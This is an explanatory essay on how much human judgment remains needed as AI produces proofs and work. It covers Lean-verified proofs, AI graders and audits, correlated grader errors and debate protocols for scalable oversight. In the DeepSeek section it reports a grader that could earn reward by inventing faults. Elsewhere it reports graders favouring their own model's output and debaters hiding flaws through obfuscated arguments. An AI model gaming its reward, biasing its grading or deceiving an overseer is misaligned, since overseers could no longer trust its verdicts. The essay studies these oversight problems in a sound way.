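Bastounis and colleagues prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than determining whether a program ever stops. Their result allows for arbitrarily bad ambiguities, so it rules out a perfect translator but does not show how often a good one fails on ordinary papers.

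### Yang–Mills: finding out what had been proved

A committee of physicists had to deal with a real case of a weak statement. OpenAI approached the committee with a Lean proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, exists as a mathematical object. The written version is 1,147 pages long, according to *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (Lausson, 2026).

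*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) is a series of statements in which the committee's five members describe their work. On 3 November they were comparing the definitions and the problem statement with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and the Lean version with the informal one. They left the computer to check that the formal proof was valid.

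On 25 November Douglas and colleagues reported that the formal theorem had at first been "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory OpenAI had constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A program could not have detected this, because the theorem was true and the proof was valid. Only people who knew what physicists mean by Yang–Mills theory could tell what was missing. The committee wrote stronger tests of its own, and the submission passed them, so OpenAI's claim survived.

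They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests. Lean does not check attribution, and a valid proof can intensify disputes over credit. Smithsonian Magazine reported that after the Navier–Stokes announcement, the mathematician Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on his sessions with the company's coding tool, where he and a colleague had put all their drafts on the problem. He got no answer about training. He said he was not accusing anyone, and OpenAI denied having seen the work in advance.

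The committee, which is chaired by a Nobel laureate, also had to decide whether to release proofs before checking them. It had held back the proof while checking it, and many people objected. Its members still think a short check before release is valuable, but they decided that a group like theirs shouldn't set the rule by itself. They released OpenAI's remaining material and marked each item as unassessed. They are recruiting more experts but can't promise to review all the other submissions they receive, and few theorems will get as much attention as this one did.

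### Aaronson–Ambainis: a short statement and a long reading

Some famous problems are much easier to state than others. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns a polynomial f of degree d whose inputs are bits and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit is the average, over all inputs, of the squared change in f when that bit flips. If v is the variance of f, the conjecture says that some bit has influence at least as large as a fixed power of v/d, however many bits there are. An expert can check a statement like this against its Lean version far more quickly than they could check the definition of a quantum field theory.

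The conjecture matters because of an argument that the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis had already made. If a quantum computer looks at its input T times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T. An ordinary computer can repeatedly read the most influential remaining bit until the polynomial hardly varies. If there is always an influential bit to read, the number of looks this takes grows only as a power of T, so a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks than an ordinary one.

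PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, completed a proof on the third day of a run. Lean accepted it. Four researchers who had settled a special case in August then read the proof, sent comments and wrote a shorter exposition.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, gives two reasons for believing the result. The proof has a Lean certificate, and experts had gone over it and understood it, though he had not yet understood it himself. These reasons cover partly different risks. The certificate rules out a gap in the logic, and the experts would probably have noticed if the proof had been of a different statement.

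He also had to correct people about what the theorem meant. It rules out one kind of speedup that most researchers never expected to exist, and it doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. But one computer scientist told 137,000 followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. The proof and the statement of the theorem were both fine, but readers still needed someone who knew the field to explain why the result mattered and how much.

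### Who has time to understand the results

OpenAI's October release left people with much more to read. According to Aaronson (2026), in *Podcast about the Topic*, the model spent about three hours on each problem it solved, and the day after the release people understood almost none of the proofs. One proof settled the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, spent nearly all her time for several weeks trying to understand the proof, with help from colleagues and an AI model. She found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

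Three weeks of full-time work is about 120 hours, or forty times as long as the model took. If each of the 372 problems needed three weeks from one expert, they would take more than 21 years in total. This crude estimate gives an idea of the imbalance, though the Unique Games proof may be harder than most and AI will get better at explaining.

Whether people still need to do this reading depends on what the proof is for. Someone who only needs to know that a theorem is true can rely on Lean once a person has checked the statement. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman argues in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that believing a theorem this way is basically an appeal to authority. But most belief in mathematics already rests on authority, and Lean at least lets others repeat the check. Repeating it can require a powerful computer, though. Buzzard's own computer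 ran out of memory on the Fermat proof, and he had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores.

For other purposes, people need to understand a proof as well as know that it is correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, among them the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the distribution of prime numbers. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge announced that he had got Anthropic models to prove it. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), the institute treats formal verification as a historic step and expects that getting from there to human understanding will be arduous. Its prize rules are based on both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

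DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, take a harder line and regard a mass release of unreadable proofs as pollution. They argued in 1979, with Alan Perlis, that mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, which requires scarce human attention. They are right that attention is scarce, but their argument goes too far if it means that a checked theorem has little value until people have absorbed it. Mathematicians who know that a conjecture is true can stop looking for counterexamples and start using it, even while the proof remains obscure.

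### STOC: more papers than reviewers can discuss

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has to choose which results deserve the field's attention. Most of the papers it considers have no Lean certificate, but the conference faces the same flood of papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* lists three concerns about AI-assisted papers for the 2027 meeting, and incorrect proofs are not among them. There may be too many papers to discuss properly, more of them may be mediocre, and their authors may be unable to answer basic questions about them.

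STOC's 2025 and 2026 meetings each had about 800 submissions. The organisers expected between 1,200 and 1,600 for 2027, and perhaps many more without new rules. The public list showed 1,665, even with a limit of five papers per author. The programme committee had 99 people, so that is about 17 papers per member. Other causes may explain part of the rise, but other computing conferences also grew sharply: submissions to SODA rose by 50% in a year, and those to ICLR tripled to 60,000.

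STOC lets authors and reviewers use AI, but every listed author must be human and responsible for the paper, and reviewers remain responsible for their decisions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* also require a talk of 20 to 30 minutes in which an author shows that they understand the work. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

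That last rule makes sense because it saves attention. Watching all the talks would take between 555 and 833 hours, but nobody has to watch them all, and a few minutes may be enough to see that an author does not understand the work. The drawback is that a good theorem can be rejected because its author explains it badly. STOC is limiting how much human judging it does, so the growth in submissions is better evidence of how much judging is needed than of how much people will do.

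### What carries over to other fields

Automation has removed the line-by-line checking of inferences, and people do almost none of it for a proof fully written in Lean. They still check that the formal statements match what was intended, and they decide who deserves credit. They have more work than before in choosing which results to read, making sense of them and explaining them, because a model can now produce in an afternoon what a group of experts needs weeks to digest. Across mathematics as a whole, people probably do a smaller share of the work of judging results but more of it in total, at least if understanding counts as part of the job.

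The problem of stating what is wanted is almost the same outside mathematics. In software, a proof can show that a program meets its specification, but the specification can be wrong in the way that the subtraction example was. This will be harder in most fields than in mathematics, because they have no shared library of exact definitions, like Mathlib, that covers terms such as "a fair absence policy".

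A proof also starts from definitions and axioms, so it can't establish facts about the world. Lean could confirm that the absence software adds up the attendance records correctly, but not that the records are true, for example that eleven people were really off sick on a Friday. Outside mathematics, a person or an AI grader has to check such facts in addition to doing everything the Yang–Mills committee did.

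The lesson about understanding applies less well to the manager. Much of mathematicians' new workload comes from wanting to know why a theorem is true, but she doesn't need to know why her software works, as long as it does and someone can fix it. If the records are reliable and the specification is right, she might have less left to judge than a mathematician with a perfectly checked proof.

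## Handing judgments to AI graders, and auditing them

A proof checker can confirm that an argument is valid, but no such program can tell whether a business plan is sensible or a legal essay is well argued. AI models increasingly can, which is another reason to expect the human part of judging to shrink. People would then need to judge only enough of the work to know how far to trust the AI grader.

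In 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* proposed asking a language model to compare two answers or score one, because human ratings were slow and expensive. Huyen reports in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time on the paper's test questions, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers also trained critique models, which pointed out faults for a person to confirm. Since then, developers have begun to let AI do the confirming too. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) covers graders that work through explicit checks before reaching a verdict, whereas earlier graders just read the work and scored it.

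### Comparing a grader with experts

A firm can test an AI grader before relying on it. At least two experts and the grader independently judge the same sample of work. The firm then compares how often the grader agrees with an expert to how often the experts agree with each other, because no grader can agree with both experts when they disagree. The firm also checks the grader for biases, such as a preference for long answers or for answers from its own model. If the results are good enough, the grader takes over the judging, and experts keep auditing a random sample of its verdicts.

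OpenAI tested a grader in this way on GDPval, whose tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked experts to compare unlabelled pieces of work, some by people and some by AI, for 220 of the tasks. Each comparison took over an hour, so they also trained an AI grader to make the comparisons. They scored a preference for the AI's work as 1, for the human's work as 0 and a tie as 0.5, and defined agreement as 1 minus the difference between two scores. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and an expert, and 70.8% between two experts.

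The gap is larger than it looks, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would reach at least 50%. Counting only agreement above 50%, the grader achieved about three quarters as much as a second expert. It also agreed less with experts about work from OpenAI's own more capable models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. The researchers left out 12 tasks that it couldn't grade reliably, for example because it had no internet access, and they still recommend human graders. The grader used GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, so a current model might do better.

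In some later studies, the AI grader agrees with experts more than the experts agree with each other. *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026) used more than 4,000 hours of expert time to judge six models' answers to 413 business questions, with two experts judging each answer. It ranked the answers by each judge's rubric scores and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. τ was 0.35 between two experts and 0.48 between the AI grader and a single expert. But the grader exaggerated the differences between models. It gave the best model an average of 4.54 out of 5, compared with the experts' 4.14, and the worst model 2.72, compared with their 3.04.

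τ depends only on the order of the answers, so stretching the scores can't raise it, although Arnal and colleagues think the exaggeration caused the higher agreement. A likelier explanation is that the grader is more consistent than a single expert, whose scores vary for reasons unrelated to quality. Whether the exaggeration matters depends on the decision. The grader ranked all six models in the same order as the experts did, so a firm could have used it to choose the best one. But a firm that approved every model with an average score of at least 4 would have approved one model using the experts' scores and two using the grader's.

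Comparing a grader with the experts' average can also make the grader look better than it is. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated emotional support from AI. On the quality they found hardest to judge, their agreement beyond chance was 0.40, where 1 is perfect. Two AI graders scored 0.63 and 0.65 against the experts' average. Averaging reduces the effect of each expert's quirks, which makes the average easier to agree with than a single expert, so these figures don't show that the graders were better than the experts.

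The result of a test also depends on whose work the AI grader marked. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) studied exam-style legal essays in Germany, where human marks vary widely. In an earlier study, 23 people marked the same 15 exams, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 6.47 points on a scale from 0 to 18. Two of the six AI graders tested in *BenGER* did well enough to replace a single human reviewer on essays written by people. A firm grading AI-written essays would need a separate test, because fluent AI prose may hide a missing step that would be obvious in a student's essay.

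High agreement can also hide the loss of a minority view. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong and Chaksangchaichot (2026) had three examiners and 26 AI graders mark 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. All 29 agreed closely on ten answers, where the marking rules were clear. On the contested answers, one examiner read the rules differently from the other two, and no AI grader consistently gave marks in that examiner's range. Choosing the grader that best matches a panel therefore favours the majority's reading. A firm may want this, but it should choose it deliberately, since the minority may be right.

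An AI grader's errors can run mostly in one direction, which a single agreement figure doesn't show. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gave an AI grader the official answers to legal questions and compared its verdicts with people's. The grader agreed with people in 88.3% of cases, wrongly rejected an answer in 10.8% and wrongly accepted one in 0.9%. People therefore agreed with about 99% of its acceptances, but would have accepted more than a quarter of the answers it rejected. With a grader like this, people could leave most acceptances unchecked and spend their time on the rejections.

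### Replacing human scores during training

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, went further and stopped using human scores partway through training a model. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained a grader for mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose, which a checker like Lean can't read. Experts first scored a sample of AI-written proofs, giving 1 to complete proofs, 0.5 to those with minor errors and 0 to those with fatal ones. The researchers then trained a model to list the faults in a proof and predict the experts' score, with a reward of 1 minus the gap between its score and theirs.

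The grader could earn the full reward for a flawed proof by predicting the right score while inventing the faults. So experts also scored the quality of its fault lists, and the researchers trained a second grader to judge whether the faults were real and justified the score. When they added the second grader's judgment to the reward, the average quality of the fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the predicted scores stayed just as accurate. But the second grader also measured this improvement, so human experts might have found a smaller one.

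As the proofs got better, the remaining errors became subtler and took people longer to find, so the researchers automated the scoring. The first grader analysed each new proof several times, and the second grader checked every fault that it reported. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If the second grader confirmed no faults in any of the analyses, the proof received a 1. The researchers discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely, and its scores matched expert judgment well in quality checks.

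The resulting model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a hard competition for undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Human experts marked those proofs, so people no longer took part in training but still judged the result. DeepSeek could also discard proofs that its graders couldn't reach a verdict on, because it needed only enough good examples to train the model. A firm that has to accept or reject a particular piece of work can't discard the difficult cases, and those may be most of what is left for people to judge.

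A later test suggests that AI graders still miss many errors in proofs. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) counted a verdict as correct only if the grader's reasons also matched those of experts. By this standard even the best grader, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, rejected only 55.8% of flawed proofs. Two other graders accepted more than 95% of valid proofs but rejected only about a third of flawed ones. DeepSeek's method of analysing a proof many times should catch more flaws. Eight analyses would all miss a flaw in only about one in 700 flawed proofs if each had an independent 56% chance of finding it. But they all come from the same model, so a flaw that one misses is more likely to escape the others.

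### How many human judgments an audit needs

Once a grader is running, a small number of human verdicts can correct a large number of AI ones. Suppose a firm's AI system answers 10,000 questions from employees, and an AI grader accepts 90% of the answers. Experts judge a random 200 of them and accept 85%. The grader had accepted 92% of those 200, so the sample happened to be slightly better than the whole. Taking off the difference of two points gives a corrected estimate of 83%. In general, the estimate is

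experts' average in the sample + λ × (grader's average overall − grader's average in the sample)

where λ is a weight that grows with how closely the grader's scores track the experts'. The example uses λ = 1.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, analyse how much human work this saves. If ρ is the correlation between the grader's scores and the experts', the grader can predict a fraction ρ² of the variation in the experts' scores. When there are many more AI scores than human ones, the AI scores determine this part almost exactly. People need to estimate only the remaining fraction, 1 − ρ², so the number of human judgments needed for a given precision falls to that fraction of what it would otherwise be. Without a grader, 1,000 human judgments would measure an acceptance rate near 85% to within about two percentage points. The table gives the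 number of human judgments needed for the same precision with a grader.

| Correlation ρ | Human judgments needed instead of 1,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 840 |
| 0.7 | 510 |
| 0.9 | 190 |
| 0.94 | 116 |

The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests which rows are realistic. In 13 studies, the correlation between AI graders and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. A grader with the median correlation would roughly halve the number of human judgments needed. The lowest correlations were mostly for open-ended counselling and for clinical texts scored on several dimensions.

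Correlation can be low even when agreement is high. Suppose 95% of the answers are good, and a grader rejects 5% of all answers at random. It agrees with the experts 90.5% of the time, but its correlation with them is zero and it saves no human work. If we ignore ties and assume that the AI's work wins half the time, GDPval's 65.7% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31, which would save only about 10% of the human comparisons.

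Disagreement among experts also limits the savings. Even a grader that perfectly predicted the average expert's view couldn't predict which expert would be unusually strict about a particular answer. The best possible ρ² is therefore the correlation between two experts. In Arnal and colleagues' data, that correlation was 0.29 for rubric scores, so even a perfect grader would leave 710 of 1,000 human judgments to make. For checklists of specific requirements, it was 0.52, which would leave 480. So on fuzzy tasks, better AI can't shrink an audit beyond this limit unless people also agree on clearer criteria.

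Besides these savings, the case for shrinking rests on how audits scale. The size of an audit depends mainly on the precision the firm wants, and hardly at all on how much work the grader handles. The same 510 judgments would be enough for ten thousand answers or ten million. As the volume grows, the share of judging that humans do for audits falls towards zero, while the amount stays the same.

The total may still grow, because a firm needs a new audit whenever something important changes. Huyen gives the example of an application whose coherence score rises from 90% to 92% in a month. The application may have improved, or somebody may have corrected a typo in the grader's instructions and made the grader more lenient. A firm that changes its models every two months and uses them for 30 kinds of work would need 180 audits a year if it audited each kind of work after every change.

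An audit also measures how much bad work gets through, but it doesn't find most of that work. In the example, the grader accepted 9,000 answers but only about 8,300 of the 10,000 were good, so at least about 700 accepted answers were bad. The 200 answers experts checked would include only a few of those. Where one bad answer could do serious harm, the firm needs a better grader or a person to check each case.

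### Grading a model as good as the grader

Developers most want to evaluate their newest models, but there may be no stronger model to grade them. Dorner and colleagues prove that a grader no more accurate than the model it grades can at best halve the number of human judgments needed, however many AI scores there are.

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and a grader judges 90 of those 100 answers correctly. At best, the grader catches all ten wrong answers and makes its ten mistakes by rejecting correct ones. Half of its 20 rejections are justified, ρ² is 0.44, and people need to make about 560 judgments instead of 1,000. If the grader instead misses five wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, ρ² drops to 0.20 and people need to make about 800. As models improve, wrong answers become rarer, and a grader that makes as many mistakes as the model has trouble picking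 them out.

The theorem assumes that people audit a random sample, that every verdict is either right or wrong, and that grading an answer is about as hard as producing one. A version of it also covers graders that give probabilities. If grading is easier, a grader that makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model can cut the human judgments by a factor of up to 2/ε. One that made a quarter as many mistakes could reduce 1,000 judgments to as few as 125. In Hard2Verify, the mathematics study described earlier, models judged steps more accurately than they wrote them, so the limit of two is probably too low for some kinds of work.

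In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, though, the savings were usually smaller than the theorem allows. For right-or-wrong verdicts on multiple-choice questions and chatbot answers, the savings exceeded a factor of two only when leading models graded a much weaker one. The experiments used 2024 models, but the argument is about the gap between grader and model, which doesn't widen just because both improve.

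The theorem limits how much an AI grader can shrink an audit. People can still judge far less than half of the work, since even a full audit of 1,000 items covers only 0.1% of a million. The limit matters most to people who need many precise audits, such as developers comparing new models whose scores differ by one or two percentage points.

### When the grader and the model make the same mistakes

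Shared blind spots, which Catalini and colleagues warn about, also affect how far we can trust an AI grader. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared mistakes in 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies built them.

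Kim and colleagues then used some of the models as graders. Each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked the mistakes it shared with them as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them down for correct answers it didn't know. Dorner and colleagues show that on yes-or-no questions, if every new model correctly answers all the questions the grader does and more, the grader ranks the new models in exactly the reverse of the true order.

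Graders also favour their own model's work. Every AI grader in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, did this, including some whose own answers ranked among the weakest. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that graders also gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own, so leaving the grader's own model out of the comparison doesn't fully solve the problem.

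A human audit reveals these mistakes. The experts reject work that the grader accepted, and the corrected estimate is right on average even if the grader is badly biased. But the mistakes lower the correlation between the grader's judgments and the experts', so the audit needs more human judgments. The bias also depends on which model's work the grader is marking, so a correction measured on one model can be wrong for the next.

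It might seem cheaper to audit one AI grader with several others, but the others often make the same errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. With k graders and an average correlation of c, the panel carries about as much information as

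k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

independent graders, which for these nine is 2.2. With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of graders would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member alone was right 71.8% of the time. When all nine gave the same answer, they were still wrong in 9% of cases.

The errors of newer, more accurate models overlap even more. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two answers. Each was right between 91% and 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent graders. Some of this overlap may come from mistakes in the answer key, which make accurate graders all appear to be wrong on the same questions. Those mistakes matter more when the graders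 make few real errors. Still, these results suggest that as AI improves, each grader will make fewer mistakes, but a second opinion from another leading model will add less.

Mixing strong and weak graders makes their errors more independent, but doesn't always make the panel more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of smaller open models. But a panel of both kinds was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% to 68.0%. Changing the type of grader may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with cheaper models built to make decisions, and found that both kinds tended to err on the same items.

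Outside evidence seems to help more than another opinion. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained small models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with AI graders deciding the reward. The 750 training questions included 12 about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that the model could answer correctly. One strict grader rejected 11 of those correct answers. The model trained with that grader then declined to name 98% of the former capitals it could name before training, although it could still give nearly all of them when the researchers blocked "I don't know".

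Replacing the grader with a panel of five hardly helped, because the others had the same doubt. The two models trained by the panel still refused 85% and 95% of the questions about these capitals. But when the grader could see the correct answer to each question, the models refused none of them. For other kinds of work, the grader could be given a source document, the output of a program or a record of what happened after somebody used the work. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, requires its grader to cite the correct information for each item in its verdict, and the paper reports almost no self-preference.

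The capitals example also shows how a random audit can miss a blind spot. The trained model's overall accuracy and its rate of "I don't know" looked normal. The 12 questions that caused the problem were 1.6% of the training set, so a random audit of 200 would include about three questions like them, too few to reveal a pattern. An auditor could instead sample each kind of question separately, but would first have to suspect that former capitals should be separated from present ones.

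Even a well-designed audit depends on the experts being right. If a grader has learned to make the same mistakes as the people who audit it, the two will mostly agree and the grader will pass the audit despite those mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues see this danger in fuzzy research tasks, and more human judgments of the same kind won't remove it.

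## How few human judgments a debate between AI systems needs

When people audit random samples, most of the work they judge turns out to be fine. They would have much less to judge if somebody who had already found a fault showed them where it was. *Debate* uses this idea by having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a judge rules on a small disputed point. Researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way to supervise AI on tasks too complex for people to judge directly. It provides the strongest theoretical case that the part people must judge can stay tiny however large the task is.

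### Checking one step in a million

The kind of debate that needs the fewest human judgments uses *cross-examination*. Suppose one AI system, the proposer, has added up a year of attendance records, and another, the critic, disputes the total.

1. The proposer writes down the result of every step.
2. The critic either accepts the whole calculation or names one step as wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, using the results that the proposer gave for the steps feeding into it.

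If the critic names step 31,207, where 212 + 1 became 214, the judge only has to check that addition. This is enough because a wrong total means at least one step is wrong, and the critic can name it. If every step is right, any step the critic names will pass.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, work out how little the judge has to read. They break a computation into s elementary steps, each of which combines two yes-or-no values into one. The judge reads the number of the disputed step, which takes log₂(s) bits, then the proposer's result for that step (one bit) and its two inputs (two bits). The total is at most

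log₂(s) + 3

bits. A computation of about a million steps needs 23 bits and one of about a billion needs 33, so making the task a thousand times larger adds only ten bits. Nearly all of these bits just locate the step. The judging itself is a single check in both cases.

Their main theorem extends this to every problem that a debate of reasonable length can settle before a judge with limited computing power. These include problems, such as who wins certain board games with perfect play, that a computer could solve with moderate memory but that might take it an astronomically long time. For all these problems, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the problem's length. The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's reasoning. The proposer writes out every step the judge would have taken to reach a verdict on the full debate, and the critic names one. Logarithmic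 growth is close to the best possible, because if the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂(n) bits.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and, more importantly here, leaves out human opinion. A computer can redo a million yes-or-no steps in a fraction of a second, so no person needs to check even one. The result reduces human judging only if it still holds when only a person can answer some of the steps, which Brown-Cohen and his co-authors list as an open problem for their bound.

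### When a step is a matter of opinion

An earlier paper, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), had already brought human opinion into debate but counted human judgments differently. It treats human judgment as an *oracle*, the computer science term for a black box that answers questions without revealing how. A computation might query the oracle about whether a clause in a contract is fair, for example. Some famous theorems about checking the work of one powerful but untrusted computer fail once the computation can consult an oracle. The paper shows that efficient checking is possible again if two systems compete. If human answers are clear-cut, the judge needs only a fixed number of them, however long the computation is.

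The paper's example is training a model to write contracts. An expert would normally have to read the whole contract to score one attempt. With debate, the expert would read only a few disputed sentences, and that number wouldn't grow with the length of the contract. The debaters also rely constantly on human judgment, but they predict what people would say instead of asking them, so only the judge's questions take up anyone's time. After training, the critic would keep looking for faults without consulting a person, so the only human judgments would be those made during training.

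People's judgments vary, so the paper has a version of debate that allows for this. Suppose an AI system reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and has to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. For each study, the proposer estimates how likely a person is to call it flawed. If the estimate for one study is 75% and the critic objects, human raters judge that study. The proposer wins if close to 75% of them call it flawed.

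Small errors in these estimates could add up over a long computation, so the theorem requires a limit on their effect. If the probability of each human answer shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than Kδ. The number of human answers needed then grows with K². If K is larger than roughly the square root of the number of steps, debate doesn't reduce the number of human answers needed.

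Even for small K, the fixed number of human judgments can be large. With K = 1, the published protocol takes about 20 million human answers to settle one dispute. The constants were chosen to make the proof work, and a practical version could presumably use far fewer, but the theorem guarantees only that the number doesn't grow with the task.

A single AI system may be enough if no individual answer matters much. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. They design protocols in which a person spot-checks the answers that one system claims people would give. This works when the final result would hold even if a small fraction ε of the answers were wrong, and the number of spot checks grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε. They consider this robustness a natural requirement because human judgment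 is error-prone anyway.

If the result depends on every answer being right, a person working with a single AI system would have to check them all. Contracts can be like this, since misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions. A random spot check will probably miss the comma, but a critic that has found it can point it out. Debate therefore has the biggest advantage over an ordinary audit when one small fault can ruin the work.

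### Flaws that neither side can find

In the debates described so far, the proposer has to write out its whole argument in steps that a careful person could check. For a large piece of software, it would have to explain why every part works. In a *recursive debate*, the proposer splits its claim into a few smaller ones, the critic picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the question is small enough for a person to judge. A dispute about a program might narrow to one function, then to one line, then to which version of a library the firm has installed. A person can look that up without understanding the program.

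But the critic may know that the argument has a flaw without being able to find it. Barnes and Christiano described this problem, which they called *obfuscated arguments*, in *Debate update* (2020), after it came up in their own practice debates. Suppose the proposer claims that a huge number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. The proposer divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains a factor. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, so both systems know that at least one of the ten claims is false. To find out which, the critic would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for such numbers. If the critic guesses the wrong range, the human judge sees a true claim and rules for the proposer.

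*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing the critic's job. The critic only has to estimate how likely each smaller claim is to be true, rather than find the flaw. The proposer then picks the estimate it considers most wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. It earns a reward in proportion to the error, but only if it got the direction right. In the last round, a person's judgment replaces the critic's estimates.

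Suppose one of ten claims is false and neither system can tell which. The critic gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Whichever claim the proposer picks is probably true, so the critic's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If the proposer hides the flaw among ten more claims in the next round, the error shrinks to one point. The proposer therefore gains almost nothing by obfuscating with an argument whose flaw it can't locate itself.

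Honest proposers must also be able to win, which requires their arguments to be *stable*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies find that a drug works, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be overturned to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If a program works only when all 100 of its parts do, ρ is 100, because a 1% chance of failure in each part could add up to certain failure. The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

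Without stability, the method rejects some sound arguments but still doesn't reward false ones, so it is less useful but still safe. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors suggest that debaters might use Lean to prove mathematical claims, where every step matters, and use this kind of debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. This kind of debate would suit a scientific review much better than a contract.

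The total number of human judgments also depends on how many debates the training takes. A person judges one small question at the end of each debate, but the number of debates needed for the scores to usefully separate honest from dishonest arguments grows as ρᵈ, where d is the number of rounds. Leaving constants aside, this is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and five rounds, and about a million for ten rounds. Developers can spread this human work over everything the trained model later does, but it is far more than a single check.

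### When the disputed step is the manager's wish

These theorems apply easily to much of the absence report. The totals already come from a list of steps, though a program can check those without a debate. Debate could help more with the rules behind the totals. If the critic objects that a half-day at the dentist shouldn't count as sick leave, the manager can settle this by answering one question, without reading the report.

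Debate could also reveal criteria that she forgot, such as one against printing employees' medical diagnoses. A report that prints them can still meet her six criteria, so the critic would have nothing to object to in a debate about whether it meets them. If the two systems instead debate whether she would accept the report, the critic can win by pointing to the diagnoses, and she will agree in seconds. This seems to be a real advantage over writing a longer rubric, because she would have struggled to think of that criterion in advance.

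The oracle is a poor model of her when she hasn't yet decided what she wants. Suppose the debate about January comes down to whether "short of people" means that a team has fewer than four staff or that nobody present can run the payroll. Her answer takes one bit, but she may need an afternoon and a talk with the team leaders to reach it, and counting bits or questions doesn't measure that time. The theorems also assume that the oracle's answers exist before the debate starts, but she may decide what she wants while reading the debaters' arguments, and their wording may influence her.

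Some questions can't be reduced to a step that the human judge can assess. For example, the systems can break the question of whether a report will lead to fair treatment of sick employees into smaller predictions, but the last step is still a prediction. The 2023 theorems cover only arguments that a person could have checked in full with enough time and care.

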